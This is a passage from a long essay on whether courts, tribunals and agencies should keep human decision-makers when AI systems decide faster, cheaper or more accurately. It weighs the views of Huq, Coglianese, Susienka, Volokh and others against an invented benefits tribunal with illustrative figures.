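# Keeping human judgment where machines are faster and cheaper

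## The question and the senses of "necessary"

Courts, hospitals, benefit offices and employers make large numbers of decisions about people, such as who receives a disability payment, who waits in jail for trial, which patient needs a biopsy and which applicant gets an interview. For many of these decisions, an institution can now use an artificial intelligence (AI) system instead of an official. The system will often be faster and cheaper, and it may also be more accurate and more consistent across similar cases. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the institution can then still justify having a person decide, and about what that person would protect. Some defend a right to a human decision, meaning a moral or legal claim to have a person make certain decisions about oneself.

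In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) describes two American cases, one in which human judgment did worse than a machine and one in which a person caught a machine's mistake. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool (software that learns patterns from past data) that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city went back to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, and she lost her claim to federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

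Huq thinks machines can plausibly take over decisions that officials make in high volume and for which plenty of past data exists. These include welfare claims, hiring, and the predictions behind bail and sentencing, but exclude much of what now goes to trial. He wrote before large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Cary Coglianese discusses Huq's article in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) and notes that these models do well at tasks that only people used to perform, so the range of decisions machines could take over is probably wider now than Huq described.

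### An invented tribunal

Suppose a tribunal hears 10,000 benefit appeals a year (all figures here are invented). Its human panels err in 12% of cases, take nine months to decide and cost £400 a case. An AI system working from the same files errs in 8%, takes a day and costs £2.

| | Human panels | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions a year | 1,200 | 800 |
| Wait for an answer | nine months | one day |
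| Cost a year | £4,000,000 | £20,000 |

Keeping the panels therefore results in 400 more wrong decisions and costs £3.98 million each year. It also makes 10,000 people wait nine months each, a total of 7,500 years.

The 400 is a net figure, so it does not show how many claimants gain and how many lose. If the system errs only in cases that the panels would also get wrong, switching to it helps 400 claimants and harms nobody. If the two sets of errors do not overlap at all, switching corrects 1,200 decisions but gets 800 others wrong, and those 800 claimants could truthfully complain that a human panel would have decided their appeals correctly.

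### Prediction and judgment

The error rates also give every mistake equal weight. A claimant whom the tribunal wrongly refuses may lose her home, while a wrongful payment costs the public some money. Economists have a way of separating the question of how to weigh these mistakes against each other from the question of how often each occurs.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) starts from the standard model of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks an action x without knowing the true state of the world, θ, and receives a payoff u(x, θ). A prediction is a signal s that changes the probabilities of the possible states from F(θ) to F(θ | s), and the best action maximizes the expected payoff, ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s). The standard model takes the payoff function u as known, but in this paper someone has to spend time and effort working out what each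 action would be worth in each state. The paper calls this work judgment, which is about what matters and so about what to do, whereas prediction is about what is or will be the case.

Their simplest example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card transaction. The bank can predict whether the transaction is fraudulent, but rarely with certainty, so it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Similarly, in radiology, a machine might give a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Whether to operate still depends on how bad a needless procedure is compared with a missed cancer, and the scan contains no information about that.

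The same calculation applies to the tribunal. Suppose the system gives a claimant a 40% chance of being entitled to the benefit. If a wrongful refusal is as bad as a wrongful payment, the tribunal should refuse, because refusal is more likely to be right. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, the expected harm of refusing is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the expected harm of paying is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the tribunal should pay. In general, it should pay whenever the chance of entitlement exceeds a/(a + b), where a is the harm of a wrongful payment and b the harm of a wrongful refusal. This threshold is one half when the harms are equal and one quarter when b is three times a. A better system will improve the 40% estimate, but it will not determine how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment.

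Most institutional decisions involve both questions of fact and value choices, and often nobody has written down where one stops and the other starts. One reason is that legal tests combine them. Whether a claimant could "reasonably" work, or whether a defendant poses an "unacceptable" risk, depends partly on facts about that person and partly on a standard that somebody has to set. Software design can also obscure the value choice. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Christine Susienka, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose credit system is designed to keep the bank out of trouble rather than to assess each borrower accurately. The system turns away some people who would have repaid, and applicants can't see the value choice behind a refusal.

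Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, roughly assigns prediction to machines and judgment to people. He argues that whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and anyone would want the more accurate tool, while the proper immigration policy is a question of values with no single right answer. The economists' model supports this division less than it appears to, because it assumes that only humans can judge. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that people can encode judgment in a machine. Someone who knows what a car should do in each situation can program it in advance, and the car then needs only to predict which situation it is in.

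They then speculate about which decisions would be left to people. In common situations, somebody already knows the best action and can program it. In very rare ones, nobody can predict well enough to do better than a default, which a machine can also apply. Human judgment would still be needed in the cases in between, where good predictions are available but nobody has yet worked out what to do with them. Even this work may not last, because people who regularly decide such cases leave a record from which others can learn to program the answer. Earlier, in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the same economists showed that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

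In a later interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb goes further and accepts that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict human judgment itself. He sees practical limits, because the data may never suffice, tastes change, and people leave much of what they want implicit. Even if machines overcame those limits, he thinks, a machine meant to serve people would still have to learn from them what they want. This last limit concerns where values come from, so it gives people a part in deciding how much worse a wrongful refusal is, but it does not obviously require a person to decide each of the tribunal's 10,000 cases.

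### What "necessary" can mean

Someone who says that a human is necessary may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the other two.

In the most familiar sense, a human is necessary for the result, because without one, decisions would be less accurate, less fair or less safe. Paar (2026) argues that judges are necessary in this sense, claiming that AI lacks the social skills for finding facts, the legal skills for assessing them and the ability to give reasoned justifications. Paar regards these as differences in kind that more computing power would not remove. Still, one can check whether they lead to worse decisions by comparing AI decisions with those of judges. In the invented tribunal, the claim is false for accuracy, because the example stipulates that the system makes fewer errors. It could still be true for fairness if, say, most of the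 system's 800 errors affected claimants with poor English.

A different claim is that a machine's decision would wrong the person concerned even if it were correct. Susienka holds this about high-stakes decisions, especially where someone such as a judge or a doctor already has duties to the person affected. She argues that respect for that person requires a moral agent to make the decision its own. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and take responsibility for what it does. She grants for the sake of argument that human experts might agree with everything the machine decided, so no error rate can refute this claim. One can still ask how serious the wrong is, and how it compares with the wrong that a tribunal does to 400 more people a year when it keeps a less accurate process.

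The claim can also mean that without a human, the act would no longer be the same act. The clearest case is a pardon, in which an official who has the power to punish chooses not to use it. If a formula released every prisoner who met a list of conditions, the prisoners would be free, and this might even be fairer, but it is hard to say that anybody had pardoned them. Verdicts may be similar. The philosopher J. L. Austin studied utterances that do something when the right person says them in the right setting. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) recalls his remark that a verdict reached properly and in good faith can still be unjust, so a ruling can be a verdict without being a good one. *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Legal Speech*, a 2026 conference paper, applies Austin's idea to AI and argues that a system can produce the wording of a ruling but cannot perform the ruling, because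 that takes authority and recognition within an institution.

An Australian tax case shows how much this can matter. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich's accountant asked the tax office to cancel about A$335,000 of interest on his tax debt. In December the office replied with a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 and stating that the sum included interest. Pintarich paid it in full. The official responsible had typed some details into a template for bulk letters and not read the letter the computer generated. In 2016 the office cancelled only a very small part of the interest, and Pintarich argued that it had already decided the matter in his favour.

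In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia judges all read the letter as Pintarich had, but ruled against him two to one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority held that a valid decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Justice Kerr dissented, writing that people sometimes decide without any explicit mental engagement and that what they decide may differ from what they intended.

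Requiring a human mind worked against the citizen here because it let the tax office go back on its own letter. The case also suggests that claims about the act are less fixed than they sound. A legislature could give a computer's output the legal force of a decision, and the majority's test would then matter much less. Anyone defending human verdicts on this ground has to say what would be lost if the law changed its definition of a decision.

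These last two claims allow for value beyond necessity, meaning whatever a human role protects even when removing the role would not make results worse. At least on the figures given, only this kind of value could justify the panels in the tribunal.

### Where in the process the person stands

Huq observes that people are already involved in machine decisions because they design the systems and choose the data. He concludes that a right to a human decision is really about when a human takes part. In the tribunal, a person could take part at four points.

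- **Deciding each case.** A panel weighs every appeal and could decide it either way. Only this role yields a human decision in the strict sense, 10,000 times a year.
- **Reviewing.** The system recommends an answer and an official checks it before it goes out. An official who signs whatever the system produces has the title of a reviewer, but nobody has then weighed the case.
- **Hearing appeals.** The system's answer stands unless the claimant contests it. If one claimant in twenty did so, panels would hear 500 cases at a cost of £200,000. Claimants who do not know that they have a good case, or are too ill or tired to pursue it, would get no human attention.
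- **Setting the rules.** People settle what counts as entitlement, how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, and which appeals the system must hand back. Schneier suggests a division of this kind.

An institution can lose the last of these roles without noticing. Goldfarb warns in the interview that an organisation choosing an AI vendor also delegates to that vendor part of its understanding of what matters. If a tribunal bought a system without asking how it trades one kind of error against the other, a software company would decide that trade-off, even if the tribunal kept its panels for appeals.

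An argument for keeping people in one role may not support keeping them in the others. Someone who believes that value choices belong to citizens has good reason to want people to set the rules, but needs a further argument for having a panel in every case. Similarly, a claimant who wants a person to consider her circumstances gains little from a committee that set the weights two years earlier.

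### Four positions and what divides them

Huq and Coglianese represent the position that institutions owe people the best available decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Susienka represents the position that a person who faces judgment has a claim to be judged by another person. A third position, for which Susienka cites the American philosopher John Dewey, is that people should keep making decisions because of what giving this up would do to them and their society. The last position is that judging requires phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so a machine that has no experiences could match every human verdict without judging.

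They disagree partly about facts, including how much better the machines are and who decides what counts as an error. *AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) contends that most objections to AI decisions rest on human-centred assumptions rather than on evidence about the quality of those decisions. Testing that claim requires looking at the evidence. Other relevant questions are whether human reviewers catch a system's mistakes or add their own, whether people want a human to decide once they know the errors and delay this causes, whether officials and citizens lose the capacity to judge when they stop exercising it, and whether any machine is or could become conscious.

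Even if everyone agreed on all of that, they could still disagree about whether a correct decision can wrong the person it concerns merely because a machine made it. Coglianese and Huq allow that fundamental value choices may be an exception to their view, and the example of the claimant with a 40% chance of entitlement suggests that a good many ordinary decisions contain such a choice. If the panels protect something, the tribunal also has to say how many wrong decisions it would accept to keep that protection. The 400 extra errors would fall on claimants, the group whose dignity the panels are supposed to respect.

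## The view that the better decision should win, whoever makes it

Defenders of this view would not let the tribunal accept even one extra wrong decision for the sake of keeping its panels. Claimants want the tribunal to get their case right, and if a machine does that more often than a panel, the tribunal owes them the machine. Set out in full, the better-decision argument has three premises:

1. An institution that decides about people owes them accurate decisions, and like decisions in like cases.
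2. For some kinds of decision, a machine meets this duty better than any group of people the institution could realistically assemble.
3. An institution that could meet its duty better and chooses not to wrongs the people who suffer from that choice.

An institution that insists on a human for such decisions therefore wrongs the people whom the human misjudges and the machine would have judged correctly.

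No process is right every time, so a duty to be accurate can't be a duty to always be right. Huq points out that the US Supreme Court treats accuracy as a property of a whole process, and that even in death penalty cases it has avoided recognising a personal right to a true finding. On this reading, each claimant is entitled to a process with a low risk of error, and on the better-decision view, that should be the process with the lowest risk available.

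On this view, the tribunal can give an answer to the 800 claimants whose cases the system gets wrong, including some a panel might have got right. Before anyone knew how the cases would turn out, each claimant faced a 12% risk of error from a panel and an 8% risk from the system, so each had reason to prefer the system. But this answer works only if the risk is spread evenly. Suppose that panels err in 12% of cases whoever the claimant is, while the system errs in 35% of cases for the 1,000 claimants who speak poor English and 5% of everyone else's. The system still makes 800 errors in total, but those 1,000 people had good reason to object to it from the start, and the duty to treat like cases alike exists to protect them.

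People often resist the third premise because they find a machine's mistake harder to forgive than a person's. In *Robophobia*, Woods (2022) argues that this bias against nonhuman decision-makers is bad for people, and that it would be a mistake, for example, to reject self-driving cars merely because they caused a single fatal accident. Their accidents should be compared with those that human drivers cause.

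### Huq's search for a justification

Huq argues mainly against Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. He finds no moral reason that supports such a right in general. Accuracy doesn't support it, because he thinks the machine will often make fewer mistakes where a person and a machine can both do a task. If the machine's mistakes fall unfairly on one racial group, going back to human officials may bring the same unfairness with more mistakes overall.

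People also value taking part in decisions about themselves, even when it won't change the result. Huq doubts that a human official lets them take part much more than a machine does. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. In a mass system such as welfare, an official may judge a claimant in minutes, expose her failings and take a dislike to her. An impersonal machine might leave her with more dignity. Huq suggests that the demand for a human might be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. Some people want a human because they hope for mercy, but he replies that nobody has a right to mercy. Much of this is conjecture about how people feel, and surveys could prove it wrong.

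A more practical argument draws on the case of Catherine Taylor, who lost her housing assistance because of a faulty background check. She had information the system lacked, and only a person could hear it from her. Huq responds with the law professor Adam Samaha's term "undue process", which means a safeguard that does more harm than good. A reviewer who can correct a system's mistakes can also overturn its correct decisions. Huq's example is federal sentencing in the United States. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed judges from binding guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. He admits that differences alone don't prove a fault.

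Letting only refused claimants appeal doesn't solve the problem, in his view, because wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. The tribunal's figures can be used to check how much this matters. Suppose 500 refused claimants appeal to panels that err in 12% of cases. If the system was wrong about 40 of them, the panels will fix about 35 of those errors but also reverse about 55 correct refusals, leaving 20 more errors than before. If it was wrong about 100, they will fix 88 and wrongly reverse 48, leaving 40 fewer. In general, appeals reduce errors only if the share of appellants with a good case is higher than the panels' error rate.

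Huq gives reasons to fear that this share is low but does not measure it. If a wrongful refusal does three times the harm of a wrongful payment, then even in the first case the panels remove 105 units of harm and add only 55. Huq argues more convincingly that correcting one person's case leaves the fault in the system. If the background check confuses people with similar names, repairing it helps everyone it would have wrongly flagged, including those who would never have appealed.

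Huq also rejects the idea that the state must use humans because it owes people reasons. Police officers stop people in the street and the Supreme Court declines to hear cases, often without explaining why. The designers of a machine, meanwhile, put reasons into it when they choose its goal and its data. Critics also object that machines judge people by what others like them have done. Huq replies that human officials generalise too, and that a machine can use evidence about the individual.

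Huq takes this complaint more seriously when an institution is assigning blame for something in the past, and he adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to explain why. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from the odds that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing. Punishing people on odds alone would not deter anyone, because the odds would be the same however they behaved. Huq thinks this rarely matters in practice, since most official uses of machine learning predict the future and don't assign blame. The tribunal falls somewhere in between. It isn't blaming anyone, but it is deciding a fact about the claimant, and she could reasonably object if it refused her only because most people with similar files weren't entitled.

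Finally, Huq considers effects on society as a whole. Cheap automated decisions could lead the state to use its powers more often, machine learning could strengthen organisations that are already powerful, and the law might develop more slowly without officials who have some discretion. He sympathises with these worries but doubts that an individual right to a human decision would help, because claimants objecting one at a time are unlikely to shift the balance of power. He does allow that such effects could justify keeping people in some roles, even if no claimant has a right to demand it.

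Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The system must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet normal industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense of calibration, in which events forecast at 40% happen 40% of the time. He would rule out machines for decisions with a moral component and for decisions where what matters has no measurable proxy, which is a common criticism of software that scores teachers.

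### Showing that a machine decides better

Coglianese restates Huq's conclusion as a right to better decisions, whether made by humans or machines. This goes further than Huq, because it would also let people complain about a poor human process that no machine could yet replace. Writing in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese says that if machines do better on the dimensions that matter, there is at least a prima facie case against a right to lower-quality human decisions. He expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine. As evidence that tastes can change, he mentions eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users are apparently more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. This example is limited, because losing a disability payment is much more serious than losing a parcel, and people choose to shop on eBay.

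A right to the better decision isn't much use unless someone can tell which decision is better. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a test for software judges. If software can regularly win opinion-writing competitions against human judges, and its operators can protect it from hacking, people should in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgment lies behind its opinions. Volokh first considers software in less powerful jobs, starting with courtroom interpreters and lawyers who write briefs, then staff attorneys who draft opinions on a judge's instructions, and finally those who also propose the result. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) describes the test as a legal version of the Turing Test, with a panel of humans comparing the opinions, and quotes Volokh's remark that it is hard to see why anyone should prefer judges "proven to produce a worse work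 product".

If persuasiveness is the measure, evaluators don't have to agree in advance on the right answer to a hard case. But a persuasive opinion can still be wrong. A skilled advocate can write well for either side, and evaluators who read only the opinion may not notice that it leaves out awkward evidence. The test also suits appeal courts, where the argument is mainly about law, better than a tribunal that has to find out whether someone can walk 50 metres. Volokh himself calls the article "unusually speculative" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Chief Justice Robots*.

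Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) makes a broader case for the machine. It is the edited opening speech for a conference debate, credited to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, "as told to" Zoe McCallum, a media, data and public lawyer at Matrix. A note adds that the views are not necessarily either author's own. The speech argues that juries make things up too, as AI systems are accused of doing, and that the systems are improving quickly. It answers the objection that AI is biased with figures on human judges, of whom 1.6% are black, up from 1.4% ten years ago, and 70% are former barristers. It then claims that an AI judge would be faster and more consistent, would give more honest reasons, and would eventually assess witnesses better than a judge who watches their faces.

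Some of these points are weak. The speech cites a study in which judges granted parole more often after lunch, but its own footnote lists research disputing the result. Judges' backgrounds are not evidence of how they decide. The claim of rapid improvement rests on a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, not how often they invent facts. The point about reasons is more interesting, because judges may reach a result first and write the justification afterwards, and nobody can look inside them to check. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how AI models process information internally, may eventually be able to check whether a model's stated reasons match how it reached its answer. The speech concedes that experts still dispute how far this field will get.

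### Delay and cost

The speech also reports that the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had a backlog of 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, with some people waiting three to five years for a trial. A machine judge could not clear that backlog alone, because juries decide guilt in those trials. The argument from access works better for benefit appeals and small civil disputes, where a slow or expensive process can deny justice just as a wrong decision can.

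This view works best for small claims, because the cost of pursuing a claim doesn't shrink in proportion to the amount at stake. Suppose that bringing a case costs a claimant £500 in fees and lost wages, which she won't get back, and that she has a 60% chance of winning. If the claim is for £50,000, she can expect £30,000 and should go ahead. If it is for £600, she can expect £360, so she should drop it even though she would probably win. A guarantee of a human judge is worth nothing to her then, because she will get a decision only if a machine can make it cheaply.

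Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads the civil justice system in England and Wales, thinks litigants may well choose a machine's answer in minutes, at little or no cost, over waiting months or years for a judge. In *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Vos (2026) says that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, reportedly 90% of them without human involvement. He also notes that people are bringing more cases now that language models help them, which will lengthen the queues unless courts handle cases faster.

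Delay alone is a weaker reason for replacing people than it seems. If the tribunal receives 10,000 appeals a year and claimants wait nine months, about 7,500 cases are in the queue. Extra panels could clear them for a one-off £3 million, at £400 a case. The existing panels could then keep up as long as the number of appeals stayed the same. The yearly cost of £4 million and the 400 extra errors would remain.

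The argument from access can also justify machines that the better-decision argument would rule out. A system that erred in 14% of cases would be worse than the panels, but it would still help someone who could never afford to reach a panel. An institution could use this reasoning to give poor people worse decisions while richer people kept their judges. The better-decision argument supports using the cheap machine instead of the panels only if the machine's decisions are at least as good.

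### Who says which decision is better

McCallum remarks in a speech that the machine at least publishes its error rate, while a human judge publishes a "finding of fact". But calculating an error rate requires knowing the right answers, and lawyers often disagree about them. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws, a state language model called Judge.AI applies them, and AI is far better than the typical federal judge at interpreting text. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome this. A lawyer who thinks judges should also consider a statute's purpose could find many of the same rulings worse. Volokh's competition wouldn't settle their disagreement, because the winner might depend on which of them sat on the panel.

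The answer also depends on how the tribunal weighs the two kinds of mistake. Suppose all 800 of the system's errors are wrongful refusals, while the panels' 1,200 errors are half wrongful refusals and half wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the system does as much harm as the panels despite making a third fewer mistakes. The system's errors come to 800 × 3 = 2,400 units of harm, and the panels' to (600 × 3) + 600 = 2,400.

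Defenders can reply that human panels need a standard too. Panels usually leave theirs unstated, so one may read "reasonably" generously and the next strictly. Designing a system forces someone to choose a standard, and if the tribunal publishes that choice, others can challenge it. Many routine questions, such as whether a claimant has lived in the country long enough, also have answers that nobody disputes.

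Where people do dispute the standard, the tribunal can compare the system and the panels under each reasonable version of it. If the system does better under all of them, the tribunal can choose without settling the dispute. If it does better under only some, the tribunal can't tell which makes the better decisions until someone with the authority to do so picks a standard. Huq's exception for decisions with a moral component, read strictly, would exclude every appeal that depends on what a claimant could "reasonably" do. He could avoid this by having people set the standard and letting the machine apply it, but then he would need to show that the standard can be written down in advance.

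### Whether a good outcome is all that people are owed

The argument also assumes that a claimant who gets the most accurate decision available has nothing left to complain about. In UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* (2026), law professor Lyria Bennett Moses says that courts considering an AI decision-maker should look at processes as well as outputs and outcomes. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel has said that people want a human being "struggling through the difficulties of a case". A reader's letter in ABA Journal's *Courting AI* suggests that people might value this struggle even if a machine's decision were at least as correct.

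Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, replies to McCallum that her speech doesn't explain why it feels wrong to be judged by a machine. He attributes the feeling to people's ability to sense countless variations in why others act as they do, even when they can't name them. If so, humans should decide more accurately when those variations matter, and comparing error rates could show this. Downes therefore disputes the second premise, that the machine decides better, but gives no reason to prefer a human who decides worse.

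Huq's article leaves more room for this objection than his conclusion suggests. The legal scholar T. R. S. Allan holds that the law's moral claim on citizens' allegiance depends on their taking part as equals. In a footnote, Huq says he may not have a complete response to this view and simply does not find it compelling as a general matter. His article shows that several familiar justifications for a human decision are weak, but it doesn't show that only results matter.

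Defenders can give up the assumption and keep most of the argument. Coglianese's prima facie case requires only that accuracy be one important thing institutions owe people. Anyone who wants to keep the panels then has to explain what benefit they give claimants that justifies a 12% risk of error instead of 8%.

One answer is to let claimants choose whether a panel or the system decides their cases. Vos expects machine decisions to become at least as reliable as human ones, but he argues that courts should not impose them on anyone without fully informed consent. If 2,000 of the tribunal's claimants chose a panel, the panel would make 240 errors in their cases and the system would make 640 in the rest. That is 80 more than if the system decided everything, but the extra errors would fall on people who had accepted the risk. Consent doesn't mean much, though, if the only alternative to the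 machine is a nine-month wait and the claimant can't wait that long. It also doesn't cover other people who suffer from a mistake, such as the victim of a man whom a judge wrongly releases on bail.

### What the tribunal should do on this view

On the original figures, if all errors are equally bad, the tribunal should let the system decide the appeals. People would still set the standard and decide how much each kind of error counts, and auditors would test the system regularly. Claimants could appeal to a panel only if these further appeals prevented more harm than they caused.

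The same reasoning sometimes favours people. If the system errs in 35% of cases involving claimants with poor English, the tribunal should send those 1,000 cases to the panels and leave the other 9,000 to the system. This would cost £418,000 and result in 120 + 450 = 570 errors a year, compared with 800 if the system decided everything and 1,200 if the panels did. But the panels would keep this work only until someone improved the system. Once it erred in fewer than 12% of those cases too, by this reasoning the claimants would no longer be entitled to a human panel, however much they valued having one.

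## The view that a person judged is owed a person who judges

Some philosophers and lawyers would object to letting the tribunal's system decide the appeals even if it erred less often than the panels for every group of claimants. They think the tribunal owes each claimant something that only another person can give her. They disagree about whether that is recognition, a judge who lives under the same rules, a reply to her arguments, or somebody who will answer for the result. An institution could provide any one of these without the others, so each needs its own defence.

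### Someone to bear the weight

Susienka's argument is about recognition respect, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who in 1977 distinguished the esteem people earn by their merits from the respect due to anyone simply as a person. A convicted fraudster may deserve little esteem, but she is still owed full recognition respect. Susienka thinks someone subject to a grave decision receives this respect only if another person "bears the moral weight" of it. That person has to endorse the judgment for this particular individual, knowing what it will do to her life, and treat it as his own act. He shouldn't be unmoved by the decision, even if it is correct.

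Her examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. An official who only reports a system's output does not bear the weight of such a decision, and nobody bears it when responsibility is spread so thinly that no one feels it. She considers the objection that having the same machine judge everyone would treat them as equals. She answers that it would treat them all the same without anyone recognising them as equals.

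Susienka also complains that a machine would judge her by her zip code and her parents' actions, and she claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. The second claim goes too far, because a doctor who knows that 90% of patients with a certain scan result have cancer has learned something about a patient with that result. Her argument is stronger when she treats recognition as a relationship between two people, because then no amount of information about the claimant could replace it.

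Huq's hurried welfare official, who gets through a claim in minutes and takes a dislike to the claimant, doesn't give the claimant any recognition. Susienka can reply that the official needs more time and is failing in a duty that a machine doesn't have. But the claimant gains nothing from a duty that the official doesn't meet. If each panel hears ten appeals in a seven-hour day, it has 42 minutes for each. Doubling that time would roughly double the cost of a case, from £400 to £800. The tribunal can defend its panels on this ground only if it is willing to pay for enough time.

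Respect might also consist in deciding the case correctly. For Darwall, we show someone recognition respect when we give proper weight in our decisions to the fact that they are a person. A tribunal president who chooses the more accurate system because wrongful refusals ruin lives seems to do that. Susienka's best reply is that judges and doctors have duties to particular people, and that a policy which is good for claimants in general doesn't fulfil a duty to one of them. Few people would want to learn from a form letter that they are dying, however accurate the diagnosis. But this example supports having a person deliver the news and stand by it more than it supports requiring the same person to have worked out the diagnosis.

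Perhaps, then, an official could study the file, see why the system refused the claim and adopt the refusal as his own. Susienka objects to officials who report a conclusion without endorsing it, so she seems to leave room for this. But endorsement means little unless the official is free to disagree. When a panel and the system disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, and it will more often be the panel, since the panel makes more mistakes overall. An official who judges no better than a panel will therefore lose accuracy by following his own view.

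Susienka accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and she doesn't want to stop people from choosing an AI judge, for example because human officials have treated them unfairly. She thinks the public should decide which decisions to protect, and expects these to be mainly about liberty, health and relationships. Suppose that 1,000 of the tribunal's appeals decide whether someone keeps her home. Susienka's argument implies, roughly, that panels should hear those and the system should decide the other 9,000. There would then be 120 + 720 = 840 errors a year, 40 more than if the system decided everything.

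### A judge who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect machines to keep improving, so they look for a reason to keep human judges that doesn't depend on results. They base it on democratic equality, arguing that those who judge in a democracy should be open to judgment by the same process and should have to live with its effects. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that other citizens could one day try her. A machine doesn't meet this condition because it can't go to prison or lose a disability payment.

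However, many human judges could never be in the position of the person they judge. A citizen who sits as an immigration judge can't be deported, and a tribunal member with a generous pension is unlikely ever to claim a benefit. Defenders can say that the condition concerns which rules apply to a judge, not how likely she is to face them. The tribunal member then meets it, because she would go through the same process if she lost everything, but the immigration judge still doesn't. Defenders could include her by requiring only that judges live under the law of the same state, but that would hardly put her in a migrant's position, since she still couldn't be deported.

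The reversal may make judges more careful, because they know they could be tried themselves. If so, their decisions should be better, and a comparison of error rates will already include this benefit. The argument is more distinctive as a claim about equality, that nothing should rule over citizens while standing outside the law itself. The legislators who adopt an AI system and the engineers who build it do remain subject to its decisions, which someone could raise as an objection. But the people it judges can never take a turn at judging, whereas someone a jury acquits this year can sit on another jury next year.

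For the tribunal, this argument favours ordinary citizens over experts. Members chosen by lot, some of whom have claimed benefits themselves, would satisfy the condition better than a permanent panel of lawyers. The argument applies however much is at stake, whether a £50 overpayment or the loss of a home. But if lay panels erred in 15% of cases, they would make 1,500 mistakes a year, 700 more than the system.

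### A hearing as an exchange between people

A jury usually gives no reasons, so a defendant can be judged by her equals and never learn why they convicted her. Other writers care most about the reasons. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, calls bias and secrecy "easy" problems because people can picture what solving them would involve. The hard problem is whether the same ruling, word for word, would have the same authority if a machine had written it. He treats this as an open question and sets out the arguments that it would not. According to several of them, deliberation between people is part of what makes something law, as well as a way of reaching good rulings.

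One of these arguments comes from Frank Pasquale's *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019). As Avery explains it, Pasquale thinks due process requires one person to hear another and respond to her arguments in good faith, in addition to following the correct steps. Avery gives the example of a woman who goes to small-claims court to contest a fine. A system could process her statement, apply the rules perfectly and send her a correct written answer. But the hearing was also meant to give her a person who would listen to her, explain how her arguments had counted and take responsibility for that explanation.

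A judge can use a machine and still keep this promise. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the summary in a judgment. He already knew the answer and had been about to write a similar paragraph, so he could presumably have defended it himself. Pasquale's worry applies much more to a judge who approves an opinion he could not defend.

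Avery considers an objection from legal positivism, the view that what makes something law is its source, not its merits. On this view, a machine's ruling is valid law if an authorised procedure produced it. He replies that validity is separate from legitimacy in the eyes of the people the law governs. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on what people believe, and they may come to accept machine rulings. Pasquale's claim is about what a court owes the woman, so it would still hold if they did.

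A different objection is that a machine may be better at exchanging reasons. A language model could answer all 12 points in a claimant's letter and then take her follow-up questions, while a panel with 42 minutes might deal with two of the points. Defenders of human hearings often reply that the model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its decision, but this assumes that judges explain their own decisions more accurately.

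### What judges leave out of their explanations

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that judges' explanations often have the same fault, even when the judges are doing their job well. She says people want an explanation to tell them how the decision-maker actually reached the decision and what justifies it, and they want the two accounts to match. If they don't, the stated reasons are a poor guide to future decisions, and two people whose cases look identical on paper may get different answers. For example, a judge who always rules against one ethnic group might write impeccable opinions that don't explain why he ruled as he did.

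Modern AI systems have trouble providing such a match. Their internal rules may be too complex for anyone to follow, or people may follow them but not see why the features they use should matter. Some software is designed to explain a system by building a simpler model of it, but that model can't reproduce the system exactly, because an exact copy would be just as hard to understand.

Judges face a different difficulty, which Cox calls normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts. The uncertainty may be moral, but a judge may also be unsure whether to follow a statute's words or its purpose, or whether moral considerations should affect her ruling at all.

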